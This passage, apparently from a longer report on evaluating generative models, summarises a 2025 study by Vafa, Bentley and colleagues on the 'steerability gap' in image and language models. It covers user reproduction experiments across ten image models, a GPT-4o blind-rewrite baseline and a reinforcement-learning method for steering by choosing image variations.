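LAION now generates and scores 320 clips to evaluate each checkpoint, which takes about one GPU-hour. This is much better evidence than a training metric, but the evaluation isn't independent because the same scorers also select training data and supply rewards.

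### Whether people can get the output they want

A model can pass all these tests and still be hard to direct, because the developer chose the prompts. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested whether people could get a particular image from a model that was known to be able to make it. They split a user's disappointment into two parts:

- producibility gap = value of the best possible output − value of the best output the model can produce
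- steerability gap = value of the best output the model can produce − value of the output the user gets

Suppose a designer would score a perfect woodcut of a fox at 10 points, the best one the model can make at 8, and the one they end up with at 5. The producibility gap is 2 points and the steerability gap is 3. A better prompt or a better way of choosing could close only the steerability gap.

To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues generated an image from a random caption, showed it to a person without the caption, and asked the person to reproduce it with the same model. The producibility gap is zero in this test because the model has already made the target. Each person had five attempts and saw the result of each before writing the next prompt. The 277 participants worked on 554 target images, and other people judged the results.

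The study covered ten image models: four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, DALL-E 2 and 3, two versions of Flux, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. Judges rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They said they would be "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with an expected 50% if the later prompts had made no difference. This rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

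Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the image it produced. Randomness also contributed, because even the original caption would give a different image with a different seed. Letting people choose the seed made no significant difference. Restricting one model to very few seeds brought people closer to the target but reduced the range of images the model could produce.

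Vafa and colleagues then tested how much of people's improvement came from learning to direct the model and how much came from having several tries. They gave GPT-4o the first prompt from each of 100 sessions and asked for variations, without showing it the target or any of the generated images. They then used DreamSim, an automatic similarity measure, to find the image closest to the target in each set. With as many rewrites as people had, these blind edits achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts. With 20 rewrites, they achieved 87%.

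More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from trying several prompts and keeping the best result, a form of best-of-n. But GPT-4o was told to produce "more detailed" variations, and extra detail may help even without knowledge of the target, so the blind edits may overstate the role of chance.

In a smaller study, 62 people tried to get five language models to rewrite a news headline to match a target written in a particular style and tone. They could not use the new words in the target, which made the task harder than ordinary prompting. Judges preferred the last attempt to the first 47% of the time, so there was no sign of improvement.

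Vafa and colleagues also tried having users direct an image model by choosing images after the first prompt, instead of writing more prompts. In each round, the program made small random changes to the numbers from which the model generates the image, showed two variations, and let the user choose one or keep the current image. The program learned through reinforcement learning how large to make the changes, based on the round and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. During training, a simulated user always chose the image closest to the target according to DreamSim, and the reward was the final image's similarity to the target.

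The study compared the methods in a test with 500 people, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some targets came from ordinary captions, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity to the target from the first image to the last, and how often the last image was closer to the target than the first.

| Method | Gain, ordinary images | Last image closer | Gain, tile patterns | Last image closer |
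|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing variations, with reinforcement learning | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The full method more than doubled the gain from rewriting prompts on both kinds of image. Slightly more than half of the advantage came from letting people choose images, and the rest came from reinforcement learning. For ordinary images, the gain from reinforcement learning was about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

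DreamSim was both the training reward and the measure of success, so the result needs an independent check. It is more credible because real people chose the images in the final test, and because DreamSim had ranked the models in roughly the same order as human judges in the earlier study. But the steering method was tested on only one model, which was already old in 2025. No replication on newer image models seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how large the steerability gap is today.
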